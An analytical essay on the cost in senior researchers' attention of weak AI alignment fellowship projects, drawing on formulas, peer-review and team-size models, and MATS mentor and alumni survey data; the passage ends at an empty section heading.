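# Senior researchers' time and weak alignment projects: what the projects cost and how the time is rationed

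## The claim, and the three ways a project uses senior time

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including when those systems become very capable. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, testing and government policy. Newcomers now usually enter alignment through a research fellowship, where they spend some weeks or months on a project under a more experienced researcher. The newcomer is called a fellow and the experienced researcher a mentor. MATS, a large fellowship programme, called its fellows "scholars" in its earlier reports. Other newcomers work alone on small grants and post their findings on public forums.

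Nearly all of these projects rely on the same small group of experienced people to read applications, suggest questions, look at drafts and answer emails. People in the field therefore worry, though they imply it more often than they write it down, that a poor project takes hours these researchers could have spent on something better, in addition to its grant.

### What the claim is

Take a newcomer who spends ten weeks on an idea that others have already tried and dropped, and then posts a write-up that nobody uses. The write-up does no harm. But if a senior researcher put thirty hours into the project, and would otherwise have put them into an experiment that mattered, the field is thirty hours of that experiment poorer. The claim is that losses of this sort can outweigh everything the project gives back. As a sum:

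net effect = R + T − M − (h × v)

A project produces research worth R and training for the newcomer worth T. It costs M in money and uses h hours of senior researchers' time, and each of those hours would have produced v in its best other use. If R + T is larger than M, a funder that counts only its own spending would call the project worthwhile, but the project can still have a negative net value once h × v is subtracted.

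The attention cost is h × v, and the displacement is the work that the senior researcher did not do. Here v is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, rather than a wage. It depends on whether the hour would have gone to the researcher's own experiment or to a better newcomer, and it is close to zero if the researcher would have done little of value with the hour. You can get h from a calendar, but you can learn very little about v from one.

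A senior researcher is someone experienced enough to set a research direction and to judge or supervise other people's work without guidance. Age and job title matter little. MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and it reports that organisations want people who fit a similar description, who can set an agenda, work independently and contribute immediately. It says research taste (a sense of which directions are promising and how large a project should be) is perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

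A weak project is one whose expected research value and expected training value are both low. A newcomer's project to repeat a published experiment may add little to knowledge, but it is not weak if the newcomer can expect to learn a great deal from it.

The word "expected" matters too, because it ties the judgement to what people could have known at the start. Plenty of sound projects fail, and a clear negative result can save the next person the trouble. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay critical of the field, describes two invented newcomers who each get a few months of support. Alice works on the hard problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she isn't making progress, and moves into technical governance with nothing to show. Bob works on debate, which the essay describes as easier, and gets small but tangible results. Judged by output, Alice's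 project is the weak one, but the essay argues that Bob is the one who made no progress on anything important. Whether or not that is right about debate, results are a poor guide to whether a project was worth a senior researcher's time when it began, and whoever decides whether to give the hours has to do so before the results are known.

Finally, the marginal project is the one a programme would drop first if it had slightly less capacity. Arguments about growth are about this project, since a programme can do excellent work on average and still gain nothing from its last few places. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS allocated places by what one more fellow would be worth to each mentor, up to a limit the mentor had named. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's only fellow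 might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. The retrospective adds that the applicants who only just missed a place were generally quite talented. If so, the marginal project at MATS that winter was probably not weak, and examples for the attention-cost claim have to come from elsewhere.

### Two complaints that are easy to confuse with it

One complaint is that most alignment work is useless. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes this complaint, arguing that researchers drift towards problems that are easy to make progress on, like a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. It proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. The argument does not consider senior researchers' time. It would apply equally to useless work by someone who never asks for help, even though that work takes up none of their time.

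The other complaint is that safety research can speed up dangerous capabilities. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay by a founder of Apollo Research, then a new safety organisation, concedes that many research agendas carry some risk of this. Its examples are building AI agents for testing and new findings in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). This complaint is about the effects of a project's output and may apply most to the best projects, whereas the claim about senior researchers' time applies even if the output has no effect.

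### Mentoring, review and discussion

Mentoring is the most visible of the three channels. In a hypothetical example, a mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week over a ten-week programme, and spends another hour each week on drafts and messages, gives that fellow twenty hours. The mentor normally benefits too, and Rocket and colleagues count research assistance and practice at supervising among the benefits. A weak project provides little research assistance and may well need more meetings, since the mentor has to supply the question, notice that the first approach has failed and suggest another.

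Review takes time from people who may never meet the newcomer. It covers applications, grant proposals and papers, and much of it is spent on work that never happens. In the same MATS round, MATS tried to spare mentors some reading by screening applicants first, and hired a testing company, CodeSignal, to check their programming. It could afford to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to go through every application by hand to choose who would take the test. One mentor, who had to follow a formal scoring process because they knew an applicant personally, complained that it took a lot of time without offering huge benefits.

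Grantmaking raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a survey of what the field has published about its hiring needs, cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, together giving out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They have so little time that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. Zurek notes that many grantmakers are quite junior, so not all of this is senior researchers' time. One reason, a grantmaker told Zurek, is that moving an effective senior person into grantmaking usually means losing too much of their other work. The field has already chosen to protect some of its senior people's time, and as a result less experienced people help decide where the money goes.

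Discussion is the hardest channel to count. It includes forum threads, requests for advice, emails from strangers and conversations at conferences. In one case, somebody with a plan for one-to-one conversations with AI researchers emailed several people in the field for their opinions. One recipient replied publicly, explicitly so that the others could point to the reply instead of each writing much the same email. Such repetition is probably common if *Most people start with the same few bad ideas* is right, because experienced people then explain the same few mistakes to each newcomer.

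### Why the cost stays out of sight

Projects aren't billed for the senior time they use. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), MATS Research's call for applications to a ten-week programme, offers each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or roughly $30,000 over the ten weeks before housing, meals and travel. It also offers mentorship from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, but puts no figure on it. Even a fee for mentors would only measure what they will accept for their time, when what is lost is the work they would otherwise have done.

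There are other reasons why people rarely add up this time. Most requests are small, and a researcher who agrees to twenty of them can lose a week without ever deciding to. The person who approves a project is often not the one whose time it will take. For example, a funder can back a newcomer who then writes to six researchers for advice. The field loses experiments that nobody runs and papers that come out later than they might have, and these losses leave no record. That also makes them easy to exaggerate, because someone who dislikes a project can always say that it wasted important people's time, and nobody can check which experiments it displaced.

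### How many newcomers, and how many people to guide them

Zurek projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The estimate covers about twenty programmes and is partly extrapolated from figures that end in late 2024.

The size of the field is uncertain. Zurek, writing in spring 2026, found no good estimate for that year and used one that Benjamin Todd made in 2023. The compiler of a more recent count, from September 2025, listed organisations known for AI safety work and estimated the staff at each. The totals were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is consistent with that of Rocket and colleagues, who estimated that there were around 500 technical researchers in early 2024. The count is still rough, because it leaves out most academics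 who work on safety outside a safety organisation and probably gives too much weight to some broad institutes.

One year's fellows outnumber the whole counted field by about two to one, but that ratio overstates the load because a fellow needs a mentor only while the programme runs. If every programme lasted ten weeks, like the MATS one, and they were spread evenly over the year, about 380 to 480 fellows would be at work at a time. Suppose that one in four of the 600 technical staff is senior enough to supervise, which is a guess because nobody seems to have counted. Each senior person would then have about three fellows, if all of them agreed to mentor all year round. That is a heavy load for people with their own research, but not an absurd one. Someone also has to read the applications, and programmes turn away far more people than they admit.

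### Who holds what

MATS comes closest to officially stating the premise. Its theory of change, quoted by Rocket and colleagues, calls mentor time its limiting constraint and says that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". That preference makes sense if each mentor has a fixed number of places, because a weak fellow then takes a place that a stronger one could have had, as well as a stipend.

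This claim is milder than the one in the sum above. MATS compares a weak fellow with a stronger one. It does not claim that a weak project is worse than an empty place, which is what a negative net effect would mean. Money, as well as mentor time, was short that winter, and MATS could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Nearly all the mentors it surveyed said that another fellow would slow their own projects. Since they wanted more fellows anyway, they presumably thought the delay was worthwhile, at least for applicants of that quality.

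Very few people state the full claim outright. The bluntest version comes from a forum argument over whether alignment needs thousands more researchers. One participant answered that many, perhaps most, of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers instead, and that top researchers often complained that their working environment got worse as it filled with people who had less context. This is one person's account of private interviews, and he said that not everyone reported it. The argument also appears in the public reply to the emailed plan, where the objection was that the conversations would take an enormous number of hours from people who could be doing safety research. Most other writers say that experienced supervisors are scarce but don't spell out what that means for weak projects.

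The main reply is that mentoring is how the field gets its senior researchers. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, the Apollo founder accepts that mentorship is a huge bottleneck, but answers that "great mentors don't fall from the sky", that everyone senior was junior once, and that many fairly junior people would already make decent mentors. The founder also argues that it is hard to predict who will matter, so the field should spread its bets, and that the opportunity cost of backing new organisations is minimal because most of the people involved could not otherwise contribute. This last point does not fully answer the claim about senior researchers' attention, because it considers the newcomers' time rather than the time of the people they will ask for help.

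There is a little evidence on how much a newcomer gains. *Most people start with the same few bad ideas* reports its author's tentative impression that a training programme the author ran saved the median participant about three years on the way to maturity as an alignment researcher. If that is even half right, T can be very large, and thirty hours of a mentor's time would be small by comparison. But this is the organiser's own impression, and it concerns participants in general, whereas the attention-cost claim concerns the worst projects, where there may be no such gain. A person can therefore accept both the attention-cost claim and large gains for newcomers in general, as MATS Research more or less does. It treats the shortage of supervisors as the field's bottleneck, and its priority is to develop people who can eventually mentor others.

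## Models of when a project costs more attention than it returns

To see what attention alone does to the balance, leave the grant money out of the sum and add a benefit that it lacked, which is what a project reveals about the newcomer:

net value = R + T + I − (h × v)

R and T are still research and training, and h × v is the attention cost. The new term, I, is the value of information about the person. A fellow who copes well with a hard problem becomes easier to hire, and one who hates the work finds that out in ten weeks instead of three years. But information only has value if it changes what somebody does, so I is zero if an employer would have hired the fellow anyway.

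### The break-even hour

Net value is zero when v = (R + T + I) / h, so a project is worth the time as long as the best other use of an hour yields less than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 30 hours of a mentor's time and returns as much as 45 hours of the mentor's own research. It returns 1.5 per hour, against 1 for the mentor's research, so the mentor should take it on. Then a second applicant proposes a project that would return 2 per hour, and the mentor has room for only one. The first project hasn't changed, but its net value is now 45 − (30 × 2), or −15.

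A programme with more good applicants than places should compare each fellow with the best applicant it turned away. By that standard, even a decent project can look like a poor use of senior researchers' time.

An hour also becomes more valuable as the mentoring load grows, because people give up their least useful hours first. Two hours a week of mentoring might replace some routine meetings, while fifteen would take time from experiments. A mentor's eighth fellow therefore displaces more valuable work than the first, even if each takes 30 hours.

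A mentor also doesn't have to commit all the hours at the start, so a programme can take on many weak projects if it stops them early. Suppose four projects would take 30 hours each, and one would return 60 hours' worth of value while the other three would return nothing. Finishing all four would take 120 hours for a return of 60. If the mentor can tell which project is good after five hours on each and drops the rest, the mentor spends 20 hours on the trials and 25 more on the good project, which is 15 hours less than the return. This only works if five hours are enough to tell and the mentor is willing to end a project that someone has just started.

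### The cost of finding a useful proposal

The time senior researchers spend reading proposals can also be estimated. If a share q of proposals is useful and each takes t hours to judge, finding a useful one takes t/q hours on average. With t at one hour and q at 5%, a reader spends 20 hours per useful proposal, 19 of them on weak proposals that never become projects.

Suppose a quick filter passes 30 of 100 proposals to the reader, including four of the five good ones. The reader spends 30 hours on them, so the reading time falls to 7.5 hours per good proposal found, but one good proposal is lost. In general, if the filter passes a share p of all proposals and a share s of the good ones, the reading time per good proposal found is (p × t) / (s × q), where t is the time to read one proposal and q is the share of all proposals that are good. The filter reduces this time whenever s is larger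 than p. A coin toss leaves it unchanged because it passes half of the good proposals and half of the bad ones.

The 7.5-hour figure is an average, so it can mislead someone deciding how strict the filter should be. That decision depends on how long it would take to find the one useful proposal the filter rejected. A senior researcher would have to read all 70 rejected proposals, which would take 70 hours. The reading is justified if a useful proposal is worth 100 senior hours, but not if it is worth 50. People who think a single newcomer might make a major discovery therefore have a reason to prefer loose filters, even if they agree with everyone else about how bad the typical proposal is.

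Filtering also takes time. If a senior researcher sorts the proposals at six minutes each, that adds ten hours in total and raises the time per find from 7.5 hours to ten.

The case for filtering is stronger when nobody has time to read every proposal. A reader with 30 hours finds one and a half good proposals on average by picking at random, and four by using the filter. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calls the relevant ratio verification pressure. It is the number of claims arriving in a given period, multiplied by the effort needed to check each one and divided by the checking capacity in that period. Up to a pressure of 1, reviewers can in principle check a large part of what comes in, and above 1 they have to be selective. A hundred proposals that take an hour each to read, with 30 hours of reading time, give a pressure of 3.3.

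That ratio rises as writing gets easier. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if each researcher can produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays the same, the time available for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. Higher volume alone doesn't make a reader's hour less productive, however. If the number of proposals doubles from 100 to 200 and the same 5% are useful, finding a useful one still takes 20 hours, and the reader leaves more good proposals unread. The time per find rises when the extra proposals are worse. If the second hundred contains nothing useful, q drops to 2.5% and each find takes 40 hours.

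### The Verification Bottleneck

A review system can also get worse when the number of researchers stays the same and the editor makes no mistakes. Achim (2026) shows this in *The Verification Bottleneck* with an economic model of peer review in which three parties make choices.

In Achim's model, only the researcher knows how good their project is. An editor first announces how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate they are. Each researcher then chooses a scope, which everyone can see. The editor wants to maximize verified knowledge, defined as the expected scientific contribution that review establishes. Reviewers volunteer hours without knowing which papers they will get. They give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more, and each extra hour is a greater burden than the last.

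Researchers in this model want to be reviewed, since review turns their claim into accepted knowledge. If the claim is found wrong, they lose only the effort they put in. This describes a newcomer hoping for a senior researcher's attention rather well, though it is a slightly odd picture of a journal.

The editor would like to direct scrutiny towards stronger work, where an hour of it establishes more, but can see only a submission's scope. So the editor gives ambitious submissions the scrutiny that researchers value, and relies on the effort of producing them to deter weaker researchers. In an invented example, a weak researcher would gain 10 from the review given to an ambitious paper, but producing one would take 12 of extra effort, so the researcher writes a modest paper instead. If an AI system halves that effort to 6, the gain exceeds the effort, and the weak researcher does better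 by imitating the stronger ones.

The editor can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. The editor can demand still more scope from strong researchers, but reviewers then have more material to get through. The editor can also give strong work less scrutiny, or weak work more, so that there is less to gain by imitation. Achim shows that at advanced levels of technology, the best policy tends to give the strongest researchers less scrutiny, and the weakest more, than an editor who could see quality would choose. A third option is to treat both groups alike. The editor cannot keep the original distinction going indefinitely, because Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for strong work, while still verifying something of value in it, eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

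From some level of technology onwards, the most knowledge an editor can get from a given number of reviewer hours stops rising and may fall. Once writing takes little enough effort, the only temptation that still matters is for weak researchers to imitate strong ones, and deterring them was easier slightly earlier, when writing took more effort. Any arrangement that works now would therefore have worked then with the same hours and the same result, so the editor could have done at least as well.

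Up to this point the reviewers' hours have been fixed. Let H be the hours they give and K the knowledge they verify. Reviewers look at the average return, K/H, and when it falls they give less time, which reduces K again. If the cost of one more hour of reviewing rises in proportion to the hours already given, the total loss is the original loss multiplied by

2 / (2 − e)

where e measures how strongly verified knowledge depends on hours. Say that e is 0.5, so that 10% fewer hours mean about 5% less knowledge. If cheaper writing costs the system 3% of its verified knowledge at unchanged hours, reviewers withdraw until hours are down by 2% and knowledge is down by 4%. With e at 0.8 the same 3% grows to 5%. Withdrawal makes the loss noticeably bigger in these examples, but it doesn't make the system collapse.

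The decline can also level off once the editor has stopped distinguishing between researchers, because making writing even easier can't reduce that distinction any further. Achim does, however, give conditions under which the decline continues indefinitely. A fall in verified knowledge need not leave everyone worse off overall, since researchers also save effort.

The result depends on quality being hidden from the editor. If the editor could see it, easier production would leave both reviewer hours and verified knowledge at least as high as before. Achim therefore finds that an early signal of quality helps if applicants can't fake it, and that faster checking helps too. A submission fee helps if it rises with scope. A flat fee may deter some people from submitting, but it doesn't separate weak work from strong because both pay the same.

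How much of this applies to alignment depends on how programmes choose people. A programme that relies on polished written proposals is in much the same position as Achim's editor, while one that uses a timed test, an interview or a reference from a former supervisor has something closer to the early signal. The problem is worse in a small field like alignment, where senior researchers also do the reviewing. Achim treats reviewers and researchers as different people, but notes that if they were the same people, easier production would draw them away from reviewing and reinforce the problem.

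Achim does not fit this model to data. The decline begins beyond a threshold, and nobody knows whether current technology has reached it. Achim also assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but no quicker to check. If checking speeds up too, the two effects oppose each other, and the model cannot show which is larger.

### Whether more people slow the work down

Once newcomers have a place, the concern shifts from selecting them to supervising them, and the best-known version of that concern comes from software. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that managers are wrong to treat people and months as interchangeable. He summed up the consequence in what is now known as Brooks's law, which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

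Brooks gives two reasons why adding people to a project creates extra work. New people must be trained in the technology, the goals and the plan, and this effort grows in proportion to their number. Everyone must also coordinate. If each of n people must coordinate separately with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 links between them, so a team of four has six links and a team of eleven has 55.

Brooks's worked example shows how training alone can cancel out the benefit of adding people. Three programmers have four months for a job that should take twelve person-months, and the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people with one month to go. The project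 will still be late, even without counting the work lost when the team divides the job up again.

Later studies of programmers partly support the idea. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 GitHub projects, chosen to cover the full range of team sizes. They found that members of larger teams each produced markedly less, which they attribute to changes in how team members worked together. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analyses with four different tools and found a negative relationship between team size and productivity every time. By contrast, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than the team, though less so once a team had more than ten members. Gote and colleagues suspect that positive results like this can come from poor selection and handling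 of the data.

Even the negative findings are weaker than Brooks's law. If doubling a team cuts each member's output by 30%, the team still produces 40% more. The studies also compare teams of different sizes rather than measuring what happens when people join a late project.

All of this work concerns people who are building one thing together. Gote and colleagues excluded projects with a single developer. Brooks made an exception for work that people can divide up without talking to each other, such as picking cotton, and independent research projects are fairly close to that. A mentor with ten fellows on ten separate projects has ten links to maintain, whereas a single team of the same eleven people would have 55. Every fellow still needs some training, but the total grows only in proportion to the number of fellows. An extra independent project therefore adds its own h and doesn't slow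 the others, unless the mentor is already so busy that v has started to climb.

Brooks's law applies when a fellow joins the mentor's own project, especially close to a deadline. It applies to some extent when fellows share code or when every project depends on the others' latest results. A programme that wants to protect its mentors' time therefore has a reason to prefer separate projects, although mentors get the least direct help from them.

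Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that alignment researchers in particular do not "stack". If he means that adding researchers to a problem doesn't speed up progress on it, his claim is about R. The second person on a problem contributes little, but may take up no more of a senior researcher's time than someone working elsewhere. Independent projects partly avoid this problem, since each has its own chance of success. But if researchers don't stack, twenty weak projects cannot together do the work of a strong one, so anyone who defends having large numbers of newcomers has to argue that some of their projects are good or that the newcomers gain from them.

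### When fellows become mentors

The models so far treat senior hours as something that projects use up. On the opposing view, a mentor's hours are an investment, because some fellows later supervise others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 fellows receive 30 hours each. They cost 600 hours. One of them becomes a mentor and gives 300 hours a year, so the hours are repaid in two years, and everything after that is profit. If m is the share of fellows who become mentors and a is the number of hours each of them gives in a year,

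years to repay = h / (m × a)

Here that is 30 / (0.05 × 300), or two. The number of fellows drops out, so a large programme repays its hours no faster than a small one. Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Years to repay 600 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One fellow in 10 becomes a mentor | 1 |
| One fellow in 100 becomes a mentor | 10 |
| Half of the new mentors would have become mentors anyway | 4 |
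| New mentors need three years before they can start | 5 |
| Three-year wait, and an hour loses 20% of its value each year | about 10 |
| Three-year wait, and an hour loses 30% of its value each year | never |

The last two rows assume that alignment work is more urgent now than later. If an hour loses 30% of its value each year, an hour in the fourth year is worth about a third of an hour today. A mentor who started then and never stopped would give back the equivalent of roughly 340 of the 600 hours invested. With a three-year wait, mentoring returns less than was invested once the annual loss is more than about 23%. People who agree on the facts about mentoring can therefore disagree about whether to do it because they expect advanced AI at different dates.

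One in twenty is a low share by academic standards. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports an "academic reproductive number", roughly the number of doctoral graduates per faculty post. It averaged between 5 and 10 in most engineering disciplines from 2006 to 2021, which gives a graduate about a 10 to 20% chance of a post. The comparison is loose because a doctorate takes years of supervision and a fellowship takes weeks.

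The two-year example leaves out a limit, which is that a field needs only so many supervisors. A mentor who gives 300 hours a year, at 30 hours a fellow, trains ten fellows a year and 100 in a ten-year career. If five of those fellows become mentors, the number of mentors grows fivefold each generation, which can happen for a while in a young field. Once the field stops growing, each mentor needs only one successor, so the share of fellows who become mentors falls to one in 100. That new mentor then needs a whole ten-year career to repay the hours spent training all 100 fellows. The investment model therefore yields a surplus of mentoring hours only while the field is expanding, and someone has to fund that expansion.

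Measuring the return in mentoring hours has a further problem. The displaced hours might have gone into experiments, and mentoring that only produces more mentors never produces any experiments, so the return must eventually come as research. The example probably understates the return from mentoring, because someone senior enough to supervise also does research. If the new mentor spends 1,200 hours a year on research besides the 300 on fellows, and would not otherwise have worked in the field, their combined hours replace the 600 senior hours within five months of the mentor starting.

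That large return belongs to the one fellow in 20 who became a mentor. If nobody could have predicted which fellow that would be, each of the 20 can be credited with a twentieth of the return. But if selectors could have seen that the future mentor was almost certainly among their top ten candidates, the other ten took 300 hours with almost no prospect of repaying them by becoming mentors. Cutting the programme in half would then have reduced the repayment time from two years to one. The investment model is a good defence of training programmes, but it is a defence of the marginal project only if selectors can't tell the candidates apart.

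## What mentors and hiring managers report

These models show what follows if mentoring displaces good research, but not whether it does. Mentors are the people most likely to know, and MATS surveyed the mentors in its winter 2023-24 programme. No survey of alignment mentors published since then seems to be more detailed. MATS has since mostly studied its fellows. For instance, its review of the four-month extension that followed the programme drew on surveys of fellows and conversations with MATS staff.

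### What one more fellow displaces

MATS asked its mentors what they would have given up to take on one more fellow. Rocket and colleagues report that 95% would have taken time from their own projects and 20% from their other fellows. MATS had at most 23 mentors that winter, so 95% must mean everyone but one person, and 20% is about four people. The figures add up to more than 100%, so a few mentors must have expected to take time from both.

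MATS also asked mentors how they would have spent the winter if they had not mentored for the program at all. 74% would have spent the mentoring time on projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of it on projects they never got to that winter.

The 95% and the 74% measure different things. The 95% is about adding one more fellow to those a mentor already has. The 74% is about all of a mentor's fellows together, and it measures which work suffered, not whether any did. The other 26% of mentors also gave something up, but they lost a project that didn't happen rather than having one go more slowly.

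The 95% is unsurprising, since almost anyone with a full calendar would say that a new commitment would slow down their existing work. The survey does rule out the idea that mentors have hours to spare, but it shows little more, because the published answers don't show how much work was at stake. Someone who would have lost an afternoon counts the same as someone who would have missed a conference deadline. Rocket and colleagues use the 74% to justify a high bar for admission, and call the research that mentors would otherwise have done "highly valuable". They may well be right about its value, but that is their judgement, and the survey did not test it.

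The 20% is probably low because money was short that winter, and most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for and could have supervised more. Rocket and colleagues expect many more mentors to reach their limit if funding grows. A weak fellow would then take time from the mentor's stronger fellows as well as from the mentor's research.

A few MATS mentors said that they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two of its own that winter. Without MATS, these mentors' hours would have gone to other newcomers rather than to experiments.

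### What mentors got back

Mentors most often named helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects as benefits. The results mostly matched what mentors told MATS they had hoped for, and slightly more mentors felt they had helped newcomers and gained mentoring experience than had hoped to. But far fewer said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who expected more than ten weeks allow, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS.

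That disappointment matters when counting the time and attention mentors give up, because nearly all of them said another fellow would take away from progress on their own projects. If the fellows had been good research assistants from the start, mentors would have recovered some of the lost hours within the programme, but many apparently did not. Most of the benefit was training for both the fellow and the mentor, and its value depends on what they both do later.

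MATS also asked each mentor for the biggest thing that had happened only because they mentored. One said a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not otherwise be getting done. Another named an earlier round's line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. In separate testimonials, Vanessa Kosoy said an earlier round had led to a hire for Kosoy's research agenda, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso reported progress on ideas that had seemed important but that there had been no time for. So mentoring can delay existing projects, but it can also produce projects that would not otherwise exist.

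Other answers were more modest. One mentor assumed that without them, two fewer people would have done this sort of fellowship, though perhaps not the two they supervised, since at least one of those had another offer. The same mentor thought people become good researchers partly by putting in a lot of hours, even if some go into projects that fail. If that is right, a promising person's project can hardly be entirely weak, because it trains them whatever the result. But those hours are the fellow's own, and the argument doesn't show how many of the mentor's hours the training needs.

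Another mentor valued the mentoring experience more than the research it produced, though they said there were some unusual reasons for this. They estimated that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. They expected to take two or three interns that summer at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. Without MATS, they might have felt confident taking only one or two. Whether the field gains from this depends on the extra intern, who will also need senior researchers' time.

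On average, mentors thought the programme had made them 18% better at mentoring than they would have been without it. It isn't obvious what 18% means here, but a generous reading is that a mentor can now achieve in about 25 hours what used to take 30. A mentor who spent 60 hours on two fellows to improve that much would have to supervise about 13 more before the time saved made up for it. So the improvement is a real benefit for people who will mentor for years, but a poor reason to mentor once.

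Mentors were satisfied overall, though less so than fellows. When asked how likely they were to recommend MATS, mentors averaged 8.2 out of 10 and fellows 9.2. One mentor gave a 2, which Rocket and colleagues suspect was unrelated to the programme's quality. You would expect mentors to give lower scores if fellows get most of the benefit and mentors bear most of the burden.

### Who answered, and who was never asked

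Everyone in the survey had chosen to mentor, so it left out researchers who think mentoring would waste their time. The answers can tell MATS whether its current mentors are glad they took part. They are much less useful for persuading reluctant senior researchers to start mentoring, because those researchers probably have better uses for their time, or at least believe they do.

The mentors were also answering the organisation that assigns their fellows, so anyone who hopes to return has a reason to be polite. With around 20 answers, one person changes a percentage by about five points.

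The survey also hardly covers weak projects. Mentors rated how strongly each fellow should get support to continue in research, on a scale where 5 meant a moderate preference and 10 a very strong belief. The average was 8.1, so most mentors were presumably thinking of people they rated highly when they considered what their time had achieved. One wrote that it was "definitely worth my time mentoring them", but we can infer little from this about what the same mentor would have said about a fellow they rated 3.

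Many researchers volunteer to mentor, which is some check on what they say. For the winter 2024-25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who asked for 223 fellows in total when it expected to take 80. A commenter on MATS's announcement found the number "wild", having supposed that senior researchers were too short of time. The applicants evidently thought supervising would be worth their while, but that doesn't show that it would benefit the field overall. A mentor gets experience, research help and some prestige, while other people may bear part of the loss if the mentor's own work comes out late.

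There can be too many volunteer mentors and too few good supervisors at the same time, because people who are willing to mentor may lack the experience to do it well. A surplus of volunteers therefore doesn't show that senior researchers are plentiful.

### Two mentors' own accounts

Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, is an especially enthusiastic mentor. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2025 that he finds supervising people really fun and can have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. The interviewer said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, seven of whom were doing important work at frontier AI companies. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the page that advertises his stream (a mentor and their fellows), he has now mentored about 60 people, has spent "far too much time" on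 them and would like more.

A made-up example illustrates the arithmetic behind his view. If a mentor spends a third of the year making 15 researchers 10% more productive, the field gains one and a half researcher-years and loses a third of a year of the mentor's own research. That is a good trade unless an hour of the mentor's research is worth more than four and a half times an hour of theirs. Much of the disagreement over mentoring may be about the size of that ratio. People who believe that a handful of researchers produce most of the progress will think the ratio is far above four and a half for the best of them and want those few left alone, while people who see smaller differences will want them to mentor.

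Nanda acknowledges that he is not typical, and thinks lots of researchers supervise only "very grudgingly". A grudging mentor probably adds less than 10%, and may resent the third of a year it takes. Nanda's experience is also a poor guide to what unselected newcomers are worth, because he is strict about who gets his time. He answers an unsolicited email if he can do it within a minute, and otherwise has a high bar for replying. When strangers ask him to mentor them, he tells them to apply to MATS.

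He also advises newcomers to write to somebody less prominent, such as a person who joined his team in the last six months. Such people have more free time and, he thinks, can often mentor quite well. If he is right, some newcomers who now seek out senior researchers could go to more junior people instead, which would save senior researchers' time without turning any newcomers away. Nanda had been in his part of the field for only about four years at the time of the interview. He attributed his rapid rise mostly to luck and to joining when the field was tiny, so a newcomer today may well take longer to reach the same position.

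Ethan Perez, another MATS mentor, told Rocket and colleagues that a MATS staff member checked in with each of Perez's fellows every week and sent him notes. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. He said this to praise the staff member, and was not judging whether mentoring is worth the time. Still, his remark suggests that he had spent much of those meetings finding out how projects were going, which does not require a senior researcher.

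### What fellows say about mentors with little time

Mentors who save time by giving their fellows very little of it seem to be less useful to them, judging by a survey of former fellows. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The mentors who had given less value generally had very limited time or less experience of mentoring, while the most valuable mentors had more of both. MATS doesn't separate the two, so some of the apparent effect of time may be due to experience.

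Fellows' comments from the winter 2023-24 programme give some idea of what limited mentor time is like. One remote fellow reported that in the last two or three weeks they met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to give updates, and did the project largely alone. Another said their mentor knew the project only at a high level, which was good for intellectual freedom but left them wanting more involvement. That fellow still got enough guidance from one other fellow in the cohort and from MATS staff.

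The last comment describes a common experience. In the alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part, but 82% said the same of their peers. Rocket and colleagues found that half of the winter fellows who did not put mentorship first chose the other fellows instead. Fellows can teach each other without using senior researchers' time, so some of a programme's training value does not depend on how much of that time is available. But peers might be less useful without mentors, who chose most of them and were teaching them things they could pass on.

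Some of a mentor's help, such as a reference, also takes few extra hours once they know the fellow. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 replied. Asked what MATS had done for them, 21 credited a reference from their mentor, while 32 gave the most common answer, improved research or technical skill. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, so these figures are better for comparing the benefits with each other than for estimating how many fellows got them.

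### What organisations will take on

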